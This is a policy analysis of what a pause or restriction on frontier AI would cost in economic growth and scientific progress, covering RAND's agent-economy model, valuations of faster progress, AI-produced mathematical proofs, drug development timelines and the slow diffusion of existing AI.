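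Extra chips may not make up for the lost time, because AI now helps to build its successors and each generation may need the previous one. In estimates based on the AI Futures Project's modeling, the six-week delay to one training run has almost no effect because other research continues, but a 60-day waiting period for every new model delays superintelligence by 126 days (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). These estimates don't measure the effect on GDP, which also depends on how quickly firms put new models to use.

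Output during a pause might also be higher than the example assumes. Larsen and Dean illustrate their compute cap with a company that cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Users would wait longer for a better model but could use the current one much more, probably at a lower price. How much that is worth depends on whether a shortage of compute or the models' own limits now restrict what customers can do.

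A slowdown would also reduce the value of existing AI investments. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), the economist Justin Wolfers argues that the whole investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, and that Americans should get "a little more comfortable with losing that bet". At an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent, that is 2 to 4 percent of one year's output. This loss to investors is separate from the loss of the output that better AI would have produced.

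### What a little progress is worth

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy estimates the dollar value of a small change in the pace of progress. He supposes that American income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 for a single year, then returns to its usual rate. With GDP per person at about $90,000, everyone is $90 a year better off. The gain to today's 340 million Americans totals $765 billion over the 25 years an average person has left before retirement.

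Health adds to this. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years annually for several decades, and Clancy assumes that a year of 5 percent faster progress would make that year's gain 5 percent larger, an extra 0.005 years or 1.8 days per person. The US health department's lowest estimate of the value of a year of life is $282,000, which makes the extra gain worth $479 billion across the US population and brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. With the department's highest estimate, $1.5 million, the health gain alone would be worth $2.6 trillion.

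The rough version leaves out discounting, population change and people not yet born. Clancy's fuller model includes them and, under its default settings, also gives $1.2 trillion. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), this model follows the economy for 300 years and measures the gain as the cash that would compensate people today for going without it. Clancy works for the Abundance and Growth Fund at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, and the fund aims to speed up progress.

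At today's level, American output over 25 years would total $765 trillion, so a trillion dollars is a small part of it. The income gain is 0.1 percent of this total by assumption, and the gain including health is 0.16 percent. If output grows by 2 percent a year, the share including health falls to about 0.12 percent.

Clancy's figure works better as a unit for estimating larger losses. A pause that lowered growth by 2 percentage points for one year would cost about 20 times that figure, or $25 trillion, if health progress slowed in proportion. This is roughly 80 percent of a year's GDP, far above the 26 percent in the earlier example, because Clancy's rough method counts health and does not discount future losses. The estimate also assumes that the loss is permanent. Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly and stays ahead afterwards. If the economy instead recovered evenly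 over four years, the loss of income would be a tenth as large.

### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND study, models the case where growth stays lower for as long as the restriction lasts. It compares two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World it can replace them in any job and multiply. Tool World thus corresponds to a tools-only rule that lasts 20 years. A waiting period or a compute cap would leave AI agents in use, so the results have little direct bearing on those policies.

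Output in the two worlds follows these equations:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents doing ordinary work. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If the agents together do as much work as the human workforce (ωN = H), output immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.6. Part of the extra output then pays for more machines and more agents.

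The number of agents depends on hardware. Between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP goes into compute each year, and the price of compute falls by 15 percent a year. A conversion factor, χ, is the number of full-time agents that one unit of compute can run, and Sytsma lets it vary a thousandfold. Starting in a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as compute gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to create more agents.

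Research effort, R, drives technology:

Tool World: R = (1 + ψ_tool) × human researchers

Agent World: R = human researchers + ψ_agent × AI researchers

In RAND's model, an AI tool makes a human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, and an autonomous AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 humans. Technology grows in proportion to R, but more slowly for a given R as ideas get harder to find. Sytsma sets the exponent for this effect at 0.45, crediting work by Bloom and his co-authors, but the ratio of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu took from the same work implies an exponent of about 3. With RAND's lower exponent, ideas get harder to find much more slowly, which makes a large population of AI researchers more valuable.

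Two features of the equations make Tool World look poor. First, tools help researchers but add nothing directly to production, so in the model an assistant that doubles an accountant's speed has no effect on output. The low estimates of AI's effect are based on exactly this kind of direct gain. Second, Sytsma assumes that an agent is at least as productive as one human worker, so no simulation covers agents that are worse than people at the average job. Sytsma acknowledges that existing systems may be less productive than that.

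The uncertain values come from 1,000 random draws spread across their ranges, so the averages depend on the ranges chosen. The upper limit for compute investment, for example, represents something like a wartime mobilization, and a lower limit would have reduced average growth. Sytsma calls several of the ranges highly speculative or "pure speculation" and does not offer the two worlds as predictions.

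### Where the factor of 3.6 comes from

| | Average growth | Median growth | Average output in 2045, no AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.68 |

In the headline results, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster on average than Tool World and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. But compounding the average growth rates of 5.8 and 2.0 percent over 20 years makes Agent World only about 2.1 times as large, or (1.058/1.02)^20. With the median rates, the factor is about 1.7.

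The rest comes from a few extreme simulations. Because growth compounds, a run with very fast growth raises average output far more than it raises average growth. Sytsma notes that in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. A single run in which it is 1,000 times larger would add 1 to the average of 1,000 runs, which is two thirds of the gap between 2.1 and 3.6. An economy would have to grow by about 44 percent a year for two decades to reach that size.

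Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and their baseline of 4 to 5 percent matches Agent World's median. On their view, the typical simulation is reasonable, but the ones behind the factor of 3.6 are not. For anyone citing RAND on the cost of a restriction, 1.7 is a better figure. Even that may be too high, because the tools in Tool World add so little to growth. If they added the 0.7 percentage points that Aghion and Bunel estimated, Tool World would grow by about 2.5 percent a year and the factor would fall to 1.5.

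The extreme runs are mostly those in which compute is plentiful and agents need little of it. Of the inputs Sytsma tested, the conversion factor from compute to agents best predicts the growth gap, followed by investment in compute and the research ability of agents. In about 2 percent of runs, where agents are few and mediocre, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by 0.1 points on average. Tool World probably leads in these runs because the research equations give human researchers AI assistance there but not in Agent World.

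In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth improves only slightly. Where they make up more than 90 percent, Sytsma puts Agent World's advantage in yearly growth by 2045 at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points in different parts of the report. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit. If so, a rule that allowed some agents but kept people in most research jobs would forfeit nearly all of the gain.

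The simulations only weakly support that inference. The share of AI researchers is an outcome of the model, not a policy setting. It is high in runs where agents are cheap and numerous, and those conditions also raise growth in every other part of the economy. To isolate the effect of limiting AI researchers, one would have to compare runs that differ only in that limit.

### The value of an earlier takeoff

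Sytsma also estimates what it would be worth to bring the takeoff year forward by one. The method keeps each simulated path but, from the year before takeoff onward, replaces every year's output with the next year's:

value = sum of [Y(t + 1) − Y(t)] / (1 + r)^(t + 1 − 2025)

| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 30 percent of GDP | 70 percent | 590 percent |
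| 8 percent | 20 percent of GDP | 60 percent | 380 percent |
| 12 percent | 20 percent of GDP | 40 percent | 230 percent |

Sytsma divides the median at 8 percent by twelve to get 5 percent of GDP, or about $1.4 trillion, for each month. Reversing this figure to estimate the monthly cost of a pause would give too high a number.

The difference between one year's output and the next includes growth that has nothing to do with AI. With 2028 entered as the takeoff year, the same formula gives about 20 percent of GDP for an economy that grows steadily by 2 percent and never has a takeoff. With steady growth of 4.6 percent, the Agent World median, it gives 56 percent, close to Sytsma's 60. About a third of the median value is therefore ordinary growth, which a restriction on AI would not affect. Subtracting it leaves a loss of roughly 40 percent of GDP for a year's delay, or a little over 3 percent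 for a month's.

Moving the whole path also rules out catch-up, although Sytsma's equations seem to allow plenty of it. Agents are at work in Agent World from the start. After takeoff, the number that each unit of compute can run follows this rule, which Sytsma gives as an example:

χ(t) = χ₀ × (price of compute in 2025 / price of compute in year t)^η

In the model, the price of compute depends only on the date. If takeoff comes in 2029 instead of 2028, each unit of compute runs fewer agents in 2028 but the same number from 2029 on. The lasting loss is mainly the investment and research that a richer 2028 would have supported. The test of which inputs matter supports this, because the takeoff year varies by up to four years between runs and is not among the inputs that strongly affect growth through 2045. New simulations with a later takeoff would measure the cost of delay directly and would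 probably show that it is well below 40 percent of GDP a year.

### How large the safety benefits would have to be

RAND's main estimates support the case against restriction, but another of its results supports the case for it. Sytsma asks how much Tool World's unmodeled advantages, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth to offset its lower output through 2045.

The calculation starts by discounting each simulated path at 8 percent to a single present value, Y. It then computes a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a planner would accept in place of the uncertain one:

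CE = (average of Y^(1 − γ))^(1 / (1 − γ))

Here γ is risk aversion, or how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. A planner with a high γ cares much more about the disappointing runs than about those in which output explodes. (At γ = 1 the formula is undefined, and a logarithmic version replaces it.) The required boost is the percentage by which Agent World's certainty equivalent exceeds Tool World's.

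| Risk aversion (γ) | Boost Tool World needs | Value in years of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 percent | 2.8 |
| 1 | 21 percent | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18 percent | 2.2 |
| 5 | 14 percent | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 percent | 1.2 |

The restricted path is the better choice through 2045 if its benefits are worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of GDP. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, and surprisingly so for a model that assumes AI agents work safely and ignores the difficulty of introducing them.

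Discounting explains much of it, because Agent World's advantage arrives mostly near the end of the period, and at a discount rate of 8 percent a dollar in 2045 is worth 21 cents in 2025. A lower discount rate raises the threshold. Growing steadily at 4.6 percent instead of 2 percent for 20 years is worth 3.0 years of output when discounted at 8 percent and 4.3 years at 5 percent.

The threshold also depends on the 2045 cutoff, and rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP when Sytsma lets the growth gap persist afterwards. The method behind this range works only if growth stays below the discount rate. If growth stayed above 8 percent forever, output would have infinite value, and no finite safety benefit could match it. Opponents of restriction can use this to reject the threshold, but only if explosive growth lasts forever.

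Clancy uses a value of $282,000 for a year of life. For the average American, 1.2 years of GDP is about $108,000 and 2.8 years about $252,000, so those sums equal roughly five and eleven months of life. A tools-only rule would be worth its cost in lost output if it lengthened the average American's expected life by that much by making disasters less likely. Any medical progress lost under the rule would count against it at the same value per year of life.

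Sytsma combines the threshold with the monthly value of an earlier takeoff. At 5 percent of GDP a month, a 24-month delay costs 1.2 years of GDP, and Sytsma suggests that longer delays would cost more than safety could justify. This implies that delaying takeoff by two years costs as much as forgoing AI agents until 2045, which can't be right. Sytsma compares the cost of a ban for a very cautious planner with the median value of a year's delay, which includes ordinary growth. With a γ of 1, which stays closer to the typical run, and a cost of 40 percent of GDP for each year of delay, a delay would have to last about six years to cost as much as the ban. Catch-up would lengthen this further.

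A 20-year ban on agents would need to produce a benefit worth at least 1.2 years of GDP to be justified. A short pause would cost less, so a smaller safety benefit would justify it. Neither number is an upper limit on how long a pause may last.

### What the model assumes away

Sytsma assumes that developers have already made AI agents safe. Agents in the model never pursue goals of their own, cause accidents or need to be shut down. Sytsma makes this assumption to isolate the economic benefit so that others can weigh it against the danger, but it means the 3.8-point gap applies to a case in which a restriction would have been unnecessary. Sytsma accepts that even a small chance of catastrophe could make it rational to hold AI back, a question other economists have modeled directly.

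Sytsma also assumes that people who lose their jobs in the transition to Agent World either enjoy their leisure or move smoothly into other productive work. Unemployment, unrest or a political backlash would reduce output, at least for some years. Sytsma leaves out energy limits as well, although the report cites an estimate that AI data centers could demand 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times as much as in 2022.

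The assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for people probably inflates the result more than any other economic assumption. In the equation for Agent World, enough agents can make up for any shortage of human workers, so the bottlenecks that slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model cannot arise. Sytsma made this assumption to create an upper bound, and says growth would likely be significantly lower if the two kinds of labor depended on each other, as studies of current AI suggest they do.

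The planner compares total output, so a gain counts the same whether it goes to everyone or to the owners of a few AI companies. Sytsma warns that most people could gain little from a much larger economy if ownership is concentrated.

The model also describes a single advanced economy with no rivals, calibrated mostly on American data, that either allows agents or does not. If only the United States restricted agents, it might buy AI services from abroad and recover part of the loss, which would make RAND's estimate too high for a national rule. Or it might fall permanently behind a country that grew faster, which would add a strategic disadvantage that GDP does not measure.

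RAND's model measures only GDP, so if a cure arrives ten years late, the total includes the lost output but not the deaths of people who were waiting for it.

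## What a restriction would cost in scientific progress

Scientists build on earlier discoveries, so losing a year of research can mean losing more than that year's results. Science also benefits many more people than those who pay for it. Anyone can use a theorem for free, and a drug becomes cheap once its patent expires. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, note that some mathematical ideas become tools for the whole population decades or centuries later.

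AI companies' revenue therefore leaves out much of what faster science would be worth, which strengthens premise 3. But if only one country restricted frontier AI, its scientists could still read about discoveries made elsewhere, so the country would gain much of the same knowledge, though later and without the patents.

### The stages of research

A research project starts with a question and a hypothesis. Researchers then test the hypothesis, others check the result, and someone may eventually use it. The work at each stage differs greatly between fields.

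| Stage | Mathematics | Drug development |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which statement to prove | Which disease and which protein to target |
| Hypothesis | A strategy for the proof | A molecule that might work |
| Experiment | The search for a proof | Tests in cells, animals and small groups of people |
| Validation | A computer or a referee checks each step | Large trials, then a regulator's review |
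| Use | Later theorems, sometimes technology | Treatment of patients |

AI does best at the stages of research that take place entirely on a computer. These include nearly all the work in mathematics between posing a question and using the answer, but little of drug development beyond choosing a target and a molecule.

### Proofs of famous problems

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem by proving that the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

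The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is that certain zeros of a function called the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove this but raised the share of zeros known to lie there from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent (Anthropic (2026), *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude. He released the proof, which is more than 250,000 pages long, without a written paper, as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

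AI also overturned basic assumptions in theoretical computer science. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments lose their support, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a simplified version of an internal Anthropic model's proof that two other standard problems are slightly easier than experts believed. One of them asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had thought the running time must grow as the square of the list's length, and the proof lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 percent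 of the steps, before counting any overhead of the new method, so it won't make software noticeably faster.

These results are good evidence for premise 2, because several of them came from models more advanced than those the companies were selling. A pause that covered internal models would probably have delayed them. The evidence is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because it is unclear how much of the progress between August and November came from a stronger model and how much from further attempts.

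However, mathematics may not be typical of science. A model can try thousands of wrong proofs and waste only compute, because a program can reject each one. A biologist with a thousand hypotheses has to grow cells or treat animals to find out which are wrong. Developers can also train models automatically on math problems whose answers a computer can check. Famous problems also come with the question already chosen, often by mathematicians who spent years working out that it mattered.

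### Calculations in physics

Theoretical physics is a harder test of whether these abilities carry over, since its aim is to describe the physical world. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighboring fields much longer. Each answer was a number that could not be guessed, and the agents received no hints.

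GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after checking with the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Each agent attempted the set once under each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little, but the gap between 49 and 27 is too large to be chance.

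That gap shows how much a stronger model is worth to a physicist who needs a calculation done. It is weaker evidence of what physicists would lose in a pause, because customers already have Astra and would keep it. A successor could hardly improve on 49 out of 50, so for calculations of this size they would lose very little.

A pause would matter more for the parts of research that current agents do badly. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. In their experience using agents, which they say they cannot quantify, agents lack "taste" in problems and rarely know when to drop a problem that is too hard for a related one that is easier and just as interesting. At the time of their paper, agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in physics.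 If stronger models acquire this judgment, a pause would delay autonomous physics research by about as long as it lasted. If the judgment needs some other kind of training, a year of better models might not help much.

### Whether a solved problem is progress

Tao and the other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems but deny that this is the goal of mathematics. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists therefore call solved problems a proxy for understanding. They warn that companies now rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods. Without mathematicians to develop them, they argue, ideas conceived by AI would never become fully alive.

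Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Nguyen writes that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, but that this was already true of some human proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

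This dispute matters to the growth argument, which depends on each discovery making later ones easier. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they mainly hoped to learn methods from a proof, which is hard to do from 250,000 pages of code. But *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within about a week. AI can evidently do some of the simplifying that the medalists describe as human work. If AI systems also learn to build on one another's proofs, discoveries could accumulate even where people understand them poorly. The medalists' objection would then concern the value of mathematics to people more than its effect on growth.

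The medalists expect that AI can speed up real mathematical understanding. They object to the way companies use famous problems as benchmarks, but they do not ask for a restriction.

### Drug development

Amodei and other optimists expect the largest benefits in medicine, which also has the slowest later stages. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau (2026), *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Most of that time goes into testing in people. The median drug took 10 years to get through clinical development in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and tracks trials, compared with 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials (2026)). Finding enough patients took a median of more than 16 months per trial in IQVIA's data, so a drug that needed three such trials would spend four years on recruitment alone.

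If a drug takes 15 years to develop and 10 of those are clinical, discovery and laboratory work take about 5. Speeding up only that work can therefore save at most about 5 years.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Discovery twice as fast | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Trials and approval twice as fast | 5 | 5 | 10 |

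Even making discovery instant would save no more time than doubling the speed of trials and approval. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison of faster discovery to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

AI could still help by finding drugs that fail less often. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists rough pass rates published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): 70 percent in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety; 33 percent in Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works; and 25 to 30 percent in Phase 3, which tests it on a large scale. At those rates, 6 or 7 in 100 drugs entering trials would pass all three phases. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a higher combined success rate of 10.8 percent.

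AI-enabled programs at smaller biotech companies recently had a Phase 1 success rate of 75 percent, according to IQVIA. On the FDA's numbers, raising the Phase 1 rate from 70 to 75 percent would increase the overall pass rate by less than half a percentage point, while doubling the Phase 2 rate would double the number of drugs that pass. Phase 2 is hard because many drugs do what their designers intended in the body but still don't help the patient, and a better molecule cannot fix a poor choice of target. Bilodeau reports that the early advantage of AI drugs might not last in later trials. Verge Genomics used AI on a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early-stage trial.

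By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, and the agency should decide on it in early 2027. In June it beat a competing drug in a direct comparison (Gardner (2026), *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Whether AI discovered it is debatable, because its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received another candidate, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, in a Phase 3 trial. That stage usually lasts one to four years.

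Better drugs can also shorten the trials themselves. In a standard design with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average improvement due to the drug and σ measures how much patients vary. If the improvement is half of σ, each group needs 64 patients. If the drug works twice as well, 16 are enough. However well the drug works, a company must also treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000.

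In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects larger effects of this kind and suggests that AI simulation could replace some steps, such as certain animal tests and part of the control group. Amodei also warns that without reform, AI would "simply jam or overload" the regulatory system with new candidates. The simulations would save time only if regulators accepted them, and someone would have to show that they predict what happens in patients.

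A one-year pause in 2027 would therefore have little effect on the next decade's medicines. Most drugs that regulators will approve before the mid-2030s are already in trials or close to them. The pause would mainly delay drugs due around 2037 and later, and at a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar of benefit ten years away is worth 46 cents today. Discounting does not settle the moral question raised by the patients who would die waiting. The delay would be shorter than a year if drug candidates are already held up by a shortage of trial patients. It could come sooner and do more harm if next year's models could speed up trials already under way, as Amodei hopes.

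### Evidence on science as a whole

The best natural experiment comes from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In July 2021 scientists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures that would have taken enormous effort to determine in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. The rate at which laboratories determined structures by experiment barely changed, and early drug development had not yet shifted toward the newly covered proteins.

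AI nearly eliminated one slow step, and scientists responded by studying neglected proteins, but about five years later this had not led to new drugs. Drug companies may still develop them. The delay is to be expected if choosing a drug target depends on much more than the protein's shape.

Natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier, according to *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a *Nature* study by Hao, Xu and colleagues. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. The advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, although ambitious or well-funded scientists may still be more likely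 to take up AI.

Papers that used AI also covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped papers in a mathematical space where similar topics are close together, then compared how much of the space samples of papers with and without AI spanned. The AI papers spanned 4.63 percent less, and the scientists who wrote them engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists to the same topics. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so the result does not mean that science as a whole has become 4.63 percent narrower.

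Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report more favorable results in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* Among more than a million papers, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as novelty combined with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new concepts. Both studies can be right, because papers can be original individually and still crowd into the same few areas. Neither establishes how today's agents would affect science, since most of the methods they cover are older forms of machine learning.

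After an internal review, MIT declared in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a 2024 working paper that had seemed to offer the missing measurement of AI's effect from laboratory to product (MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025)). The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, claimed that an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers had led to 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations, according to The Decoder. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the paper had thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on it. They worried that it was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science, so it is worth checking whether estimates from late 2024 and early 2025 use it.

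### Which gains need stronger models

A restriction would delay science most in fields where progress is limited mainly by the model itself. The clearest examples are open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and physics may follow if stronger models learn to choose their own questions. A pause beginning in January 2026 would probably have delayed that autumn's proofs, but the drugs zasocitinib and rentosertib would have reached the same stage of testing. The proofs will probably take many years to produce economic value, if they ever do. This is a problem for the growth argument, because a pause would delay the discoveries with the least immediate use more than the ones patients are waiting for.

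Other advances need data more than a stronger general-purpose model. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had already determined, and it is a specialized model, so a rule limited to frontier AI would not cover it. *The Thrill of Surprise*, from the University of Chicago, presents the *Nature* study team's argument that breakthroughs have historically come from new ways of observing nature. The team wants AI that extends what scientists can sense and test, which would take instruments and laboratories. Even during a pause, automated laboratories could test far more of the hypotheses that today's models already produce, though stronger models might run those laboratories better.

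Faster recruitment of trial participants, less time between trials and quicker review would shorten drug development whether or not governments restrict frontier AI. Cutting clinical development from 10 years back to 8.9, its length in 2024, would save about as much time per drug as a one-year pause could add.

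## Frontier capability and the spread of existing AI

Premise 2 is that the gains from AI depend on advances at the frontier. One way to test it is to ask how much of the expected growth would still come, and for how long, if frontier training stopped today but everyone could go on using existing models, adapting them and making them cheaper. In Guthmann's version, developers publish the weights of one of today's best models so that anyone can run it, and each team may use perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year to adapt it.

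### What a frozen frontier could still produce

The closest published estimate comes from Anthropic, whose researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that AI saved about 80 percent of the time. The researchers weighted each task by its share of the American wage bill, counted no gain for tasks missing from the sample, and assumed that the whole economy adopts the models of late 2025 within ten years. On those assumptions, AI adds 1.8 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth and 1.1 points to annual growth in total factor productivity.

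The estimated time saving of 80 percent is probably too high, because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, from 56 percent down to 14 percent, and that in some cases the work took longer with AI. If the true saving were 50 percent on every task, the extra growth would be about 0.8 percentage points a year instead of 1.8. The calculation uses the logarithm of the speedup, which is ln 2 (0.69) for a 50 percent saving and ln 5 (1.61) for an 80 percent saving.

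Either way, the gain is a level effect that is complete after ten years. The table applies this to the earlier example, where output starts at 100 and continuing AI progress raises growth from 2 percent to 4 percent.

| Path | Output in year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| Frontier frozen, AI saves 50 percent of time | 132 | 161 | 196 |
| Frontier frozen, AI saves 80 percent of time | 145 | 177 | 216 |
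| Frontier keeps advancing | 148 | 219 | 324 |

With Claude's own time estimates, the frozen economy has about 90 percent of the gain from AI in year 10, but only 40 percent in year 20 and a quarter in year 30. With the lower saving, it has less than 40 percent even in year 10. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for a ban that lasts decades than for a pause of a year or two, during which most firms would still be learning to use what they have. The frozen paths may also understate the gain under a freeze that began now, since the models of December 2026 are far better than those in Anthropic's sample.

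Other forecasts put the value of existing AI much lower. The Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that AI spreads about as fast as earlier technologies did. It projects that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035, with the largest yearly contribution, 0.2 percentage points, in 2032 (summarized in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). The forecast is lower partly because it uses Acemoglu's dated assumption that automation is profitable in only 23 percent of exposed tasks.

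Economists also expect less from the frontier than the 4 percent path implies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for growth forecasts both overall and for a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario, so even very fast progress would add only about one percentage point. Contrary to what Cunningham had argued, the forecasts differed mainly because respondents disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

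### Why the benefits come late

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Early electric factories replaced the engine with a single large motor and kept the shaft, which saved little. The big gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the building around the flow of work. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, and the productivity boom in American manufacturing came in the 1920s. Goldman Sachs economists, whose forecast Cunningham summarizes, estimate that such a boom usually comes about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology.

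A hospital that wants AI to write discharge letters has to connect the model to patient records, decide which doctor answers for a mistake, train the staff and satisfy privacy rules. If it does everything except satisfy the privacy rules, it still can't send a letter. Conversable Economist compares such bottlenecks to the brittle rubber seal that caused the Challenger space shuttle disaster. ProMarket distinguishes deployment, which means that workers have the tools, from adoption, which means that organizations have redesigned work around them, and says deployment is far ahead.

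Regulation can cause much of the delay. Cunningham cites an estimate by International Monetary Fund economists that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 percent. The estimate assumes that regulation halves the use of AI in the work it covers, so it reflects the possible effect of strict rules more than the effect of current ones.

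Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then rises, like the shape of a J. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by a tenth, because national accounts mostly do not count a better way of working as output. When the redesign is finished, the ten return and the 100 employees make 120 units. Productivity then appears to jump by a third, but this overstates the gain because part of the rise is a return on the earlier, uncounted work.

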